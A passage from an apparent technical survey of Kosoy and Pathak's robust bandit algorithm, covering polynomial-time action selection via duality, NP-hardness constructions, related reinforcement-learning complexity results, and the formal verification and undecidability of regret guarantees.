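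The √T proof reuses the earlier lemmas on noise and reward and adds the penalty, the stopping rule and the weights. So the researchers had set up the problem and proved a first bound, and the model improved it to the best possible rate.

### Choosing an action in polynomial time

After each round, the learner only has to update an average and evaluate p, which takes some matrix arithmetic. The hard step comes at the start of each block, when it has to find the action with the highest score. Scoring one action is easy, because it only requires minimizing a bowl-shaped function over a ball. But there are infinitely many actions, so the learner can't score them all, and even a grid with 100 points along each axis has too many to check, with 10⁴⁰ points in 20 dimensions.

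The obstacle is the combination of a maximum over actions with a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak remove the minimum by duality, which replaces a minimization problem by a maximization problem with the same answer. They first write the penalty as a maximum:

λ·wᵀM⁻¹w = the maximum over z of [z·w − zᵀMz/(4λ)].

For one coordinate with λ = M = 1 and w = 3, the left side is 9. The bracket is 3z − z²/4, which equals 8 at z = 4 and z = 8 and reaches its maximum of 9 at z = 6. Every z gives a lower bound on the penalty, and the maximizing z gives the penalty exactly.

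The score is now a minimum over y of a maximum over z. A theorem by Maurice Sion allows the two to change places, because the expression is linear in y and concave in z, and both range over closed balls. For a fixed z, it is then easy to minimize over y. A linear function on a ball is lowest at the point directly opposite its direction of increase, so the minimum has an explicit formula. If z₀, z_X and z_D are the parts of z that multiply 1, x and y, and the balls have radius 1 and are centred at the origin, the learner has to maximize

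a·x + z₀ + z_X·x − ‖b + z_D‖ − zᵀMz/(4λ)

over x and z together. There is no minimum left.

This is still not a routine problem, because z_X·x multiplies two unknowns. For example, the product uv stays at 0 if we start from u = v = 0 and change only one number, but it increases if we raise both. An algorithm that increases its objective step by step can get stuck at such points, and quadratic problems of this general type are NP-hard.

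The learner's problem can be solved in polynomial time because it has few constraints. After replacing the norm ‖b + z_D‖ with an extra variable, Kosoy and Pathak obtain a quadratic objective with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, which generalize the CDT problem. The CDT problem, named after Celis, Dennis and Tapia, is to minimize a quadratic function over the region where two ellipsoids overlap.

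The theorem, in the form Kosoy and Pathak use, covers any fixed number of quadratic constraints, provided that at least one of them confines the variables to a bounded ellipsoid. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of the input and the number of digits of accuracy, so the learner can reach, in polynomial time, the precision described earlier, which limits the regret added by approximation to one point.

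The same approach works for Algorithm 1, with nine constraints, but there the best z may not exist. When the ellipsoid only just touches the set of vectors for an action, the maximum can be approached only as z goes to infinity. Kosoy and Pathak avoid this by scoring actions with an ellipsoid twice as large, which doubles one term of the regret bound. In Algorithm 2 the penalty keeps z within a ball of radius 4λ, so the problem doesn't arise.

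Algorithm 2 calls the solver once per block, so for the example it needs at most 80 calls in a million rounds. Every other calculation is matrix arithmetic on fractions of polynomial length. The program therefore runs in time polynomial in T and the length of the problem's parameters, and it satisfies the regret criterion for every α below 1/2, since √T times a power of log T eventually falls below any higher power of T. It could still be slow, because the theorem treats the number of constraints as fixed and the degree of the polynomial may depend on that number. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how long one call would take on a real computer.

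## Where polynomial-time learning breaks down

The efficient learner relies on actions and outcomes both filling balls, and on changes of action shifting the set of allowed mean outcomes without tilting it. Kosoy and Pathak show that, under standard complexity-theoretic assumptions, dropping any one of these conditions can leave a class with no efficient learner. In each case, finding a good action is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They also construct a class in which learning is hard even though planning is easy.

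### From a learner to a planner

Hard planning implies hard learning because, as described earlier, a planner can run an efficient learner in a simulated game and return the action from a random round. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the learner's regret is at most P·T^(1−α), and we want an action within ε of the best. The planner simulates T = (6P/ε)^(1/α) rounds, and after each action x it draws the outcome from an allowed distribution whose expected reward is within ε/6 of the minimum, v(x). Averaged over rounds and runs, the learner's actions then satisfy

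average of V − v(x) ≤ R_T/T + ε/6 ≤ ε/6 + ε/6 = ε/3.

Since V − v(x) is never negative, it can exceed three times its average at most a third of the time. The returned action is therefore within ε of the best with probability at least 2/3.

The planner must be able to sample these near-worst outcomes in polynomial time. To see why, suppose action B always earns 0.5, while action A always earns 1 if a logical formula in the hypothesis can be made true and 0 if it can't. A learner can ignore the formula, try A once and keep whichever action is better, but a planner has to decide whether the formula can be made true, which is NP-hard. The argument doesn't apply here, because the planner would have to solve the same problem to simulate A's reward. Kosoy and Pathak's constructions meet the sampling condition, because a short calculation gives an outcome that is the worst or close to it.

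### Actions with corners

Under the linear constraints of the tractable class, v is a convex function of the action. If x lies halfway between two actions, the adversary can answer x with the midpoint of its most damaging replies to those two, so v(x) is at most the average of their values. So when the actions form a polytope (a solid with flat faces), at least one of its corners is a best action.

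This makes the problem easy if there are few corners. A simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any dimension, has only d + 1 corners in d dimensions. The agent can treat each corner as a separate action and run Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that makes no assumptions about the rewards. Exp3 runs in polynomial time, and its regret is of order √(dT) up to logarithms. The same method works for any short list of actions.

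A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, so Exp3 is useless when n is 100. Kosoy and Pathak reduce MAX-CUT to planning on a cube, which shows that no other efficient algorithm is likely to do better. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

Take a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3. An action is a list (x₁, x₂, x₃) of numbers between −1 and 1. An outcome has one coordinate u for each edge and a fourth coordinate s, which is the reward, and it must lie in a ball of radius 1. Under the hypothesis, the mean of u for the edge between i and j is (xᵢ − xⱼ)/12. The adversary wants s to be as low as possible, but the three u's use up some of the room in the ball. This gives

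v(x) = −√(1 − q(x)/144), where q(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₃)².

The agent should make q as large as possible.

| Action | Edges between the groups | q | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | not a corner | 6 | −0.979 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | 8 | −0.972 |

At a corner, each coordinate assigns a vertex to one of two groups, and every edge between the groups adds 4 to q, so the corner with the largest q gives a maximum cut. If a planner returns an action that isn't a corner, such as (1, −1, 0), we can move its coordinates one at a time to −1 or 1, whichever gives the larger q. In this example, moving the third coordinate to either value raises q from 6 to 8.

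For a graph with m edges, the construction divides by 4m instead of 12. The values for a largest cut of k edges and one of k − 1 edges differ by at least 1/(8m²), so a planner accurate to 1/(32m²) finds a largest cut. The learner's parameters are only the numbers of vertices and edges. The true hypothesis encodes the graph, so one learner must handle every graph of that size.

A ball of actions removes the difficulty, because maximizing q over a ball only requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. For the triangle, q reaches a maximum of 9 on the ball through the cube's corners, near (1.22, −1.22, 0), which doesn't correspond to any division of the vertices.

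### Outcomes in a simplex, and constraints that tilt

Planning is also NP-hard when the action set is a ball and the outcome set is a simplex. This may be the most natural variant, since a point in a simplex assigns probabilities to finitely many observations.

The proof again uses MAX-CUT. Each vertex i has two nonnegative outcome coordinates, aᵢ and bᵢ. The hypothesis fixes their difference at tᵢ, a linear function of the action, and the reward is the sum of all these coordinates. The adversary can reduce aᵢ + bᵢ only to |tᵢ|, so the value of an action is the sum of the |tᵢ|. The signs of the tᵢ divide the vertices into two groups, and the best action's value is proportional to the square root of the size of the largest cut.

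The last variant keeps both balls but lets the coefficients of the outcome depend on the action. Kosoy's thesis allowed such constraints. Its algorithm, IUCB, has regret of order √T for them, so the obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of data.

In this construction, the equations force some outcome coordinates to be proportional to the action's coordinates (after a rescaling), others to products of two of them, and others to products of three. A linear reward can then express a cubic polynomial in the action. Kosoy and Pathak choose a polynomial whose maximum over a ball depends only on the size ω of the graph's largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other:

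maximum = √((2/27)(1 − 1/ω)).

The maximum over a ball of radius 1 is 0.222 for the triangle and 0.192 once we delete an edge. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard. In this construction, every hypothesis allows the same single mean outcome for each action, so the adversary has no choice, the agent has nothing to learn, and the only difficulty is optimizing the action.

### Easy planning and hard learning

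Easy planning does not guarantee easy learning. Kosoy and Pathak's counterexample is a guessing game in which the true hypothesis is a hidden set U of k vertices out of n. In every round, the agent names a set A of k vertices and then sees a graph. Its reward is the fraction of pairs in A that are joined by an edge. The hypothesis guarantees only that all the pairs inside U are joined, and an adversary decides which other pairs are joined. A planner who knows U names U and earns a reward of 1. Writing down this action takes about n² steps.

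Suppose the adversary shows the same graph G in every round. If k is 3 and G has the edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, then naming {1, 2, 3} earns 1, naming {1, 3, 4} or {2, 3, 4} earns 2/3, and naming {1, 2, 4} earns 1/3. Every hypothesis whose U is a clique of G is consistent with the outcomes and has value 1. A guess that isn't a clique loses at least 2/(k(k − 1)), which is 1/45 when k is 10, so a learner with low regret soon has to name a clique. With 100 vertices and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets to choose from.

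An efficient learner would therefore solve the clique problem. We could run it on G for a polynomial number of rounds and check whether each guess is a clique of size k. If G has such a clique, at least one guess passes the check with probability at least 3/4, and if G has none, no guess passes.

This adversary always returns the same outcome, so the result holds even if the regret bound covers only adversaries of that kind. Limiting the adversary's computing power would not help. The construction also supports Kosoy's suspicion that a class can have feasible planning but no feasible learner. But it is further from the tractable class than the other three, because it has exponentially many actions that do not form a ball-like shape, and its reward multiplies action coordinates by outcome coordinates.

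### What the hardness results assume

The precise conclusions refer to two classes of problems, BPP and RP. BPP contains the problems that a randomized program can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. RP is stricter, because the program must never answer yes when the correct answer is no.

| Class | Planning | An efficient randomized learner would imply |
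|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in a simplex | NP-hard | NP is contained in BPP |
| Actions in a polytope | NP-hard | NP is contained in BPP |
| Outcome coefficients that depend on the action | NP-hard | NP is contained in BPP |
| Hidden set of vertices | about n² steps | NP = RP |

A deterministic learner would imply P = NP in each of the four cases. Most complexity theorists expect none of these equalities or containments to hold, but nobody has proved that they fail.

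These worst-case results rule out a learner that meets the bound for every problem in the family, but a program could still do well on most of the problems people encounter. In the first three constructions, the actions also differ very little in value. For a cube and a graph with 1,000 edges, the values of all the actions lie within 0.000125 of each other, although the reward ranges from −1 to 1. A planner that may lose 0.001 per round could therefore pick any action. The regret criterion can't be met because it requires average regret to fall below every such tolerance after a polynomial number of rounds. The proofs don't show that a fixed tolerance of 0.001 is infeasible.

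### Tractable and intractable reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a similar boundary. For Markov decision processes with a small number of states S and actions A, *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first tractable algorithm with the best possible regret, of order √(σSAT) over T steps. Here σ measures how much the starting state can affect total reward in the long run.

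When there are too many states to list, researchers assume that some part of the problem is linear in d known features of the state and action. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these features. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm with regret of order σ√(d³T), regardless of the number of states.

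Efficient learners now exist even when an adversary changes the losses between episodes and the agent sees only the losses it incurs. The first work on this problem had a regret of K^(14/15) over K episodes, or about 398,000 for a million episodes, ignoring other factors. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) reduces the rate to √K, or 1,000, in polynomial time. The transition probabilities stay fixed, so this adversary has less freedom than one in robust reinforcement learning.

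Weaker assumptions concern only the value of an action, meaning the expected total reward from taking it and then following some policy. If these values are linear for every policy, an agent can get enough data to learn, but computation is a problem. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions. Records of total reward go out of date when the policy changes, so the algorithm stops changing the policy in states it has explored well. Its regret is of order √(d²H⁶T) for T episodes of H steps with d features. With ten features and ten steps, this bound guarantees nothing for about the first million episodes. For random transitions, known algorithms need either an intractable optimization or a simulator that can return to earlier states.

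If only the policies in a given set have linear values, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set becomes NP-hard, even if the learner can query a simulator at any state. Karimi and Tan (2025) prove this in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*. The 0.05 gap doesn't shrink as the problem grows, unlike the gaps in the bandit constructions. If only the optimal policy's values are linear, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an exponential lower bound that nearly matches the best known algorithms.

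Another condition, linear Bellman completeness, requires that one step of planning from a linear value function produce another linear value function. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) describes efficient learning under this condition as an open problem in general. Ke and colleagues note that adding a feature can make the condition false. A designer therefore can't safely include every feature that might matter.

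An agent might pass its hard calculations to a supervised learning program, since such programs often work well in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, show that this isn't always enough. They study block Markov decision processes, in which complex observations reveal a simpler underlying state through an unknown decoding rule. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn to act well in all of them, even if it can call a subroutine that solves the matching prediction problem and the subroutine's running time isn't counted. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) is about which subroutines would suffice. Kosoy and Pathak use their guessing game to show that a planner isn't enough for robust bandits, and they leave open which subroutines would be.

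Partial descriptions of an environment can make even simple questions computationally hard. In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set. If shared factors link the adversary's choices at different states, computing the reward a fixed policy guarantees can be NP-hard, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves by a reduction from the clique problem.

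### Planning with traps

All the regret bounds above assume there are no traps. When traps are possible, there may be no regret bound, and a natural alternative is maximizing average reward under a prior. If the prior is a short explicit list of small Markov decision processes without traps, Thompson sampling approaches this optimum in polynomial time, but it is almost sure to enter a trap eventually if there are any. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* reports that finding the best policy when there are traps is NP-hard, even if every hypothesis is deterministic. With N hypotheses, even approximating the optimum to within an error of order 1/N is NP-hard.

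A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent sets the variables of a logical formula to true or false, one at a time. The formula has N clauses, each a statement such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". There is one hypothesis per clause, and all N are equally likely. If hypothesis j is correct, a light comes on as soon as clause j is true. After setting the last variable, the agent earns 1 per round forever if the light is on and 0 otherwise.

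While the light is off, the agent sees nothing that could guide its next choice, so a policy amounts to a single assignment of the variables. Its average reward is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Finding the best policy therefore means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard even though each hypothesis needs only about two states per variable. An assignment that satisfies every clause earns 1 and any other earns at most 1 − 1/N, so an error smaller than 1/N would reveal whether the formula can be satisfied.

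If the agent could start again after failing, two attempts would always be enough. It could first set every variable to true and then, if that failed, set every variable to false, since each clause contains either a plain variable or a negated one.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for approximation algorithms and matching limits on what any efficient algorithm can achieve. It was unclear how hard the exact problem was, but Kosoy thinks good approximation results are much less likely if it is PSPACE-hard.

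### Learning in a world that is easy to simulate

The real world may be easy to simulate even if it is hard to describe, so a designer might ask for low regret in every environment that an efficient program can generate. For pure prediction, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, construct an efficient universal predictor, assuming that NP problems are easy on average. But they also recall an older result that an efficient learner for all efficiently sampled distributions would break a form of one-way function. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

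Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, avoid this barrier by setting a weaker goal. In each round, their learner sees an item, predicts its yes-or-no label, and then sees the correct label. The items can come from any process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time limit, however strongly they depend on one another. The labels come from a fixed rule in a class of VC dimension d, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. A single algorithm has sublinear regret for all these processes. It predicts labels using samples from a universal simulator, which combines all the processes within the time limit, so it doesn't have to learn the process itself.

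The result holds only if the rule is in the class and fixed before the items appear, and the algorithm needs a subroutine that finds a rule to fit given examples. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in T^d, which is 10³⁰ when T is 1,000 and d is 10. The general bound behind the result also includes a term proportional to T/log(1 + N/T), where N is the number of simulated sequences. If N is a fixed power of T, the guaranteed average regret falls at a rate of 1/log T, which is slower than the regret criterion requires. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only halves this term's contribution to the bound on average regret.

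Voitovych and colleagues get a faster algorithm from a simulator that can continue any partly observed sequence. If one-way functions exist, however, no efficient program can continue sequences this way for the universal simulator. Also, unlike an agent, whose actions affect what happens to it, the learner makes predictions that never affect the items it sees later.

### Choosing a class that a program can handle

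A regret criterion over too rich a class has no feasible implementation, even if an agent with unlimited computing power could satisfy it.

A designer can sometimes make the problem tractable by accepting a lower benchmark. In the triangle example, the problem is in the tractable class if the agent uses only actions in the ball of radius 1 inside the cube. The largest q in that ball is 3, so the best guarantee falls from −0.972 to −0.990 per round, a loss of 0.018. The efficient learner can approach this lower guarantee. In higher dimensions the loss may be greater, because the cube's corners lie further outside the ball.

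The agenda's more ambitious answer is to search for new descriptive languages. The most concrete proposal, compositional polytope-MDPs, starts from small Markov decision processes without traps. In each one, a policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state in the long run, and the possible lists of these frequencies form a polytope. The language uses two operations to combine the small processes.

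One operation puts processes side by side without interaction. In the earlier world of 20 objects, if the reward is a weighted sum over the objects, a planner can solve twenty problems of ten states each instead of one with 10²⁰. The other operation stacks processes that run on different timescales. For example, a shop manager might set prices once a month and serve customers from minute to minute. The slow process depends only on how often each event happens in the fast one, so those frequencies act as a single action in the slow process. Kosoy suggests that this gives a precise meaning to instrumental values, because success in the fast process matters for what it contributes to the slow one.

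The polynomial-time planner needs suitable conditions on the reward, and the language can't yet express objects that affect one another on the same timescale. Kosoy lists an infra-Bayesian version as future work, and the hardness result for polytopes suggests a possible obstacle. Maximizing a linear reward over a polytope is easy, but adding an adversary can turn the problem into MAX-CUT.

Two other candidates, string machines and infra-Bayesian logic, are less developed. String machines build automata from diagrams. One version can describe any computer program, so researchers would have to restrict it, and it is still largely unknown how the restrictions would affect what it can express and how much computation it needs. In infra-Bayesian logic, statements stand for sets of probability distributions or generalizations of them. Its higher-order version, which seems more natural for describing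 environments, still lacked a complete definition in 2023. Kosoy saw hints that the simplest version might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, but had no proof.

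## Proving that code meets the bound

Kosoy and Pathak prove their √T bound for an algorithm on paper. To show that a particular program meets the regret criterion, one must also show that the code implements the algorithm and that certain assumptions about the world in which it runs are true. The mathematical proof only has to be done once. Program verification can prove that code computes what a mathematical definition specifies, but the result applies only to the code that was verified. The assumptions about the world can be supported only by evidence.

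### From the theorem to the machine

| What someone has to establish for the √T learner | Kind of link |
|---|---|
| In every block, the average outcome is close to the average of the true means | Mathematics |
| An outcome that nearly fits the true hypothesis earns nearly what that hypothesis guarantees | Mathematics |
| The learner completes at most about q·log₂(1 + 3T/q) blocks, where q is the number of coordinates of w | Mathematics |
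| Duality turns the search for the best action into a single maximization | Mathematics |
| The solver's action scores within κ of the maximum | Mathematics for the method, verification for its code |
| The stored numbers are the ones in the proof | Verification |
| Every move takes polynomial time | Mathematics for the number of steps, verification for the code |
| The machine runs the code correctly and fast enough | Assumption about the world |
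| The program's inputs and outputs are the model's actions, outcomes and rewards | Verification for the encoding, assumption for the sensors and motors |
| Some hypothesis in the class is true | Assumption about the world |

The first row requires more than a standard estimate of noise, because the learner looks at the outcomes to decide when a block should end. An estimate for one block, fixed in advance, could fail for exactly the blocks that end because their averages look unusual. Kosoy and Pathak therefore bound the noise over every interval of rounds at once. This loosens the bound only slightly, because the number of intervals, at most T², enters it only through a logarithm. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds, outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and we accept a failure probability of one in a trillion. The average outcome is then within 0.22 of the average true mean for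 a single block of 10,000 rounds fixed in advance, and within 0.30 for all blocks of that length at once.

The solver is probably the hardest part to verify. The program can compute an exact lower limit on the score of the action it returns, so a short check confirms that the action is at least as good as reported. But the regret proof also requires that no other action scores much higher, and the program relies entirely on Bienstock's theorem for this. Someone would have to verify an implementation of Bienstock's algorithm, or write a second program that proves an upper limit on all the scores.

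Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 decimal digits, too few for the solver's tolerance of 3 × 10⁻²⁷ in the earlier disc example. Kosoy and Pathak use exact fractions instead. They round the solver's answers to a grid whose spacing is a power of 2 to keep the fractions from growing too long. A floating-point version might learn just as well, but it would need its own error analysis.

A bad interface can invalidate the guarantee even if the code behind it is correct. In the earlier example, the mean outcome satisfies y₁ + y₂ = x. If the sensors always read 0.01 too low in total, the theorem still applies to the readings, because y₁ + y₂ = x − 0.01 is another hypothesis in the class. But if the program drops every digit after the second, the error depends on the outcomes, and the adversary can change it from round to round. The recorded means may then not satisfy any fixed equation.

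Rounding at random avoids this. For a reading of 0.437, the program could record 0.44 with probability 0.7 and 0.43 with probability 0.3, which keeps the mean at 0.437. Hypotheses in this class restrict only the mean, so a true hypothesis remains true as long as the rounded values stay inside the disc. Random rounding also makes the observations fractions of limited length, which the running-time proof assumes.

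### Formalized learning theory

Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the steps, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Several projects have formalized regret bounds for bandits. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber prove bounds for the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm and for explore-then-commit, which tries every action a fixed number of times and then repeats the one that did best. They also had to prove things that papers usually take for granted, such as the existence of a probability space in which the algorithm and its environment interact. In *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL*, Faber (2026)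 verifies UCB for a finite set of actions.

Their bandits are stochastic, whereas the adversary in a robust bandit can respond to the history. Kosoy and Pathak handle this with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of random steps can drift when each step may depend on earlier ones. Lean projects have already formalized related and harder inequalities. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes McDiarmid's inequality, and *AI4SLT* (2026) adds more advanced tools for Gaussian variables. The noise bound for the √T learner should therefore be feasible to formalize too.

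The closest formal relative of the √T learner appears in the supplement to a materials-science paper. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) contains a Lean proof that OFUL, an optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, has regret of order d√(T log T) in d dimensions. This proof takes 510 lines and 11 theorems, out of 1,826 lines and 57 theorems in the whole project. None of the proofs has a gap marked as unfinished, but the project takes 12 facts about matrices as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One of them is the matrix determinant lemma:

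det(M + n·wwᵀ) = det(M) · (1 + n·wᵀM⁻¹w).

Kosoy and Pathak use the same fact to show that each completed block at least doubles the determinant. The lemma is standard, but a mistyped axiom can make false statements provable, so a careful reader has to check all 12 axioms.

For reinforcement learning, *CertRL* (2020) gave the first known formal proof, in Coq, that value iteration and policy iteration converge. Both are planning methods for an agent that already knows how its actions change the world. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* also covers learning, with a Lean proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1. But proving convergence doesn't limit how long learning can take. Pitt's delayed learner also eventually reaches low average regret on any fixed problem, so a proof that code meets the regret criterion has to include an explicit rate.

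A formal proof can also depend heavily on its assumptions. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents built on a language model with fixed weights. The agents learn by writing down lessons and reusable policies. All thirteen numbered results have Lean proofs, and the main result bounds regret by a sum of allowances for different kinds of error. Some of these allowances may be assumed limits, for example on how far the real agent departs from an idealized one.

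Regret per task goes to zero only if every allowance grows more slowly than the number of tasks. One allowance adds a loss of h for each run of at most b tasks. If h is 1 and b stays at 100, the bound never falls below 0.01 per task. Li and colleagues derive all the conditions for one concrete agent, but anyone applying the theorem to another agent has to establish them again.

### A verified program that learns

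These formal proofs concern mathematical descriptions of algorithms. Merten, Bagnall and Stewart (2018), in *Verified Learning Without Regret*, proved a regret bound in Coq for a program that runs. It implements multiplicative weights, which gives every action a weight of 1 at the start and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it sees the cost c of every action, a number between −1 and 1, and multiplies that action's weight by 1 − ηc. With k actions, its average regret against the best fixed action is at most

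η + ln k/(ηT).

For 1,000 actions and 20,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.0186, which gives a bound of 0.0372 per round.

Merten and colleagues connected this theorem to the code by program refinement. They began with a short mathematical definition of the algorithm. They then expressed the algorithm in a small programming language with exact rules for each command, and built an interpreter for that language that stores the weights in balanced trees. They proved that the language's rules allow everything the interpreter can do, and that the definition allows everything the algorithm can do in that language. The regret bound for the definition therefore holds for the interpreter too.

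The code cannot use the best η exactly, because that value contains a logarithm and a square root and no fraction equals it. Merten and colleagues therefore proved a separate bound for an inexact η. Choosing 1/64 loosens the bound only slightly, from 0.0372 to 0.0377. They also avoided rounding errors by storing weights as exact fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, but these fractions get longer with every multiplication. If costs have eight binary digits and η is 1/64, each round adds up to 14 binary digits to each weight, so 1,000 weights can take 35 megabytes after 20,000 rounds.

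Coq translates the program into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and unverified OCaml code sends and receives its messages. Users have to trust that code, as well as the translation, the compiler and the hardware. The theorem limits the number of rounds until regret is low, but the regret criterion also limits the time per move. Multiplicative weights is also an easy case because it has finitely many actions, receives the loss of each one and updates a weight with one multiplication. Verifying the √T learner in the same way would require verifying the solver too.

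### Formal proofs written by AI

In 2018, formally proving a regret bound was a research project in itself. By late 2026, researchers were publishing formalizations alongside new theorems. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) studies an agent that picks m of d items in each round and sees only their total loss. The number of possible choices can be exponentially large, but the paper's polynomial-time algorithm describes its random choice with only d numbers. The paper comes with a Lean formalization and instructions for checking it independently.

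Formalizing a bound doesn't improve its constants. For 10 items out of 100 and a failure probability of 1%, the explicit bound of Bacchiocchi and colleagues guarantees an average regret below 0.01 only after about 900 billion rounds.

AI systems can now write fairly large formal proof projects themselves. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an automated system that produced 7,384 lines of Lean in 22 files, with ten main theorems about an optimization method. The kernel accepted the project in 155 seconds.

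This suggests that the mathematical rows of the table are becoming easier to formalize. Apart from the solver, the proof for the √T learner takes a few pages of linear algebra, a standard noise inequality and Sion's theorem. Formalizing it seems like a reasonable task for a current AI system. The same systems may also make program verification easier, but the ten theorems above concern an optimization method rather than executable code, so they are weaker evidence that the rows about code are getting easier.

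### Whether the formal statement is the right one

No automatic method can check in general that a formal statement expresses what its author meant, so *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* leaves this step to human experts. A small slip can make a theorem trivial. For example, the statement "for every hypothesis in the class, there is a learner with zero regret" is true and easy to prove, because the learner can play the best action for that hypothesis. The regret criterion requires a single learner for all the hypotheses, but Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement.

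A wrong constant can cause a similar problem. With S = 1/2, the class contains the hypothesis y₁ + y₂ = x. If someone sets S to 1 by mistake, the class excludes that hypothesis, and a valid proof no longer covers the example.

The optimization project checked its ten theorems with a program called a comparator, which confirmed in 109 seconds that they matched approved statements and used only permitted axioms. But the file of approved statements imported the proof development, so a faulty definition in that development could have changed what an approved statement meant. A later project by the same system put the statements in a separate layer without proofs.

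Another safeguard is to prove simple consequences that a correct statement should have. For the √T learner, one could prove that the class contains y₁ + y₂ = x, that always playing the same action violates the bound, and that no learner has zero regret under every hypothesis. If one of these proofs fails, the definitions probably contain a mistake.

Proving that the code meets the bound does not show that any hypothesis in the class is true. In the traffic-light example, the class assumes that the average numbers of trips to the beach and the cinema add up to a constant. If a second cinema opens halfway through the year, that constant may change. If it does, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the code is still correct.

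### Programs with a proof and trained networks

The theorem about multiplicative weights covers every sequence of costs because it concerns an update rule that fits on one line. A large neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no comparable theorem is available for such networks. Even the right specification is unclear. In *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, Stewart (2017) suggested three possible criteria for calling an image classifier correct: good performance on a test set, good performance in the real world, or a proof that it generalizes to a well-specified distribution of inputs. A test set may differ from the inputs the network receives in use.

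Proofs of generalization exist for simpler models. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* covers linear predictors with bounded weights. The bound relates errors on training examples to errors on new examples from the same distribution. It doesn't cover an agent whose actions change what it sees next, or an adversary who responds to those actions.

A designer can still put a network inside a verified program. Suppose the program uses multiplicative weights to choose in each round between a network's advice and a simple fallback rule, and is then given the loss that each would have incurred. Over 20,000 rounds, the program's average expected loss is at most 0.012 higher than that of the better option, however the network works. The guarantee is of little use if both options give bad advice.

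The comparison also uses the costs that arose while the program was switching to and from the fallback rule. Following that rule from the start might have led to different situations and lower costs. Li and colleagues address this by comparing complete procedures, each on the history it would have produced, but this requires the assumptions about the real agent.

Kosoy thinks deep learning may already satisfy the desired kind of regret bound, for a prior that nobody has yet described. If so, the missing theorem is a gap in our understanding of existing methods, and a safe agent might not need an entirely new kind of algorithm. But the claim has little content until somebody describes the prior or the class of hypotheses, because every program satisfies some regret bound. For instance, a program that always plays B has zero regret for the class of all hypotheses under which B has the best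 guarantee.

Once researchers have a class rich enough to be useful, they could try to prove a bound for a particular training method. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets such a bound, so they could not rely on one to settle the question.

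## Testing a program against the bound

An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it meets a regret bound would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it. The connection can be shown with the earlier example, in which B succeeds half the time and A at least 40% of the time, so always playing B has no regret. For any program M, we can build an agent that simulates one more step of M each round. The agent plays B while M is running and switches permanently to A once M has stopped.

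This agent runs in polynomial time, since round t requires t steps of simulation. If M never stops, the agent's regret is zero. If M stops after a billion steps, the agent can lose 0.1 per round from then on, which would break a bound of √T about 316,000 rounds later. So anyone who could tell whether the agent meets the bound at every horizon could also tell whether M stops. The construction also works with any good learner in place of "always play B".

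If a program violates a stated bound, checking longer and longer horizons will eventually reveal the violation, as long as there is a way to check each one, but if the program complies, the search never ends. The result is about a single test for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving a bound for a particular one.

### Checking a fixed number of rounds

For a fixed horizon, with finitely many actions and outcomes, the check is a finite calculation that starts from the last round and works backwards. Write W(s) for the lowest expected reward that the agent can still collect after history s, and π(x | s) for the probability that it plays x next. W is zero when the game is over. Before that,

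W(s) = Σₓ π(x | s) · min_P Σ_y P(y) · [r(x, y) + W(s, x, y)],

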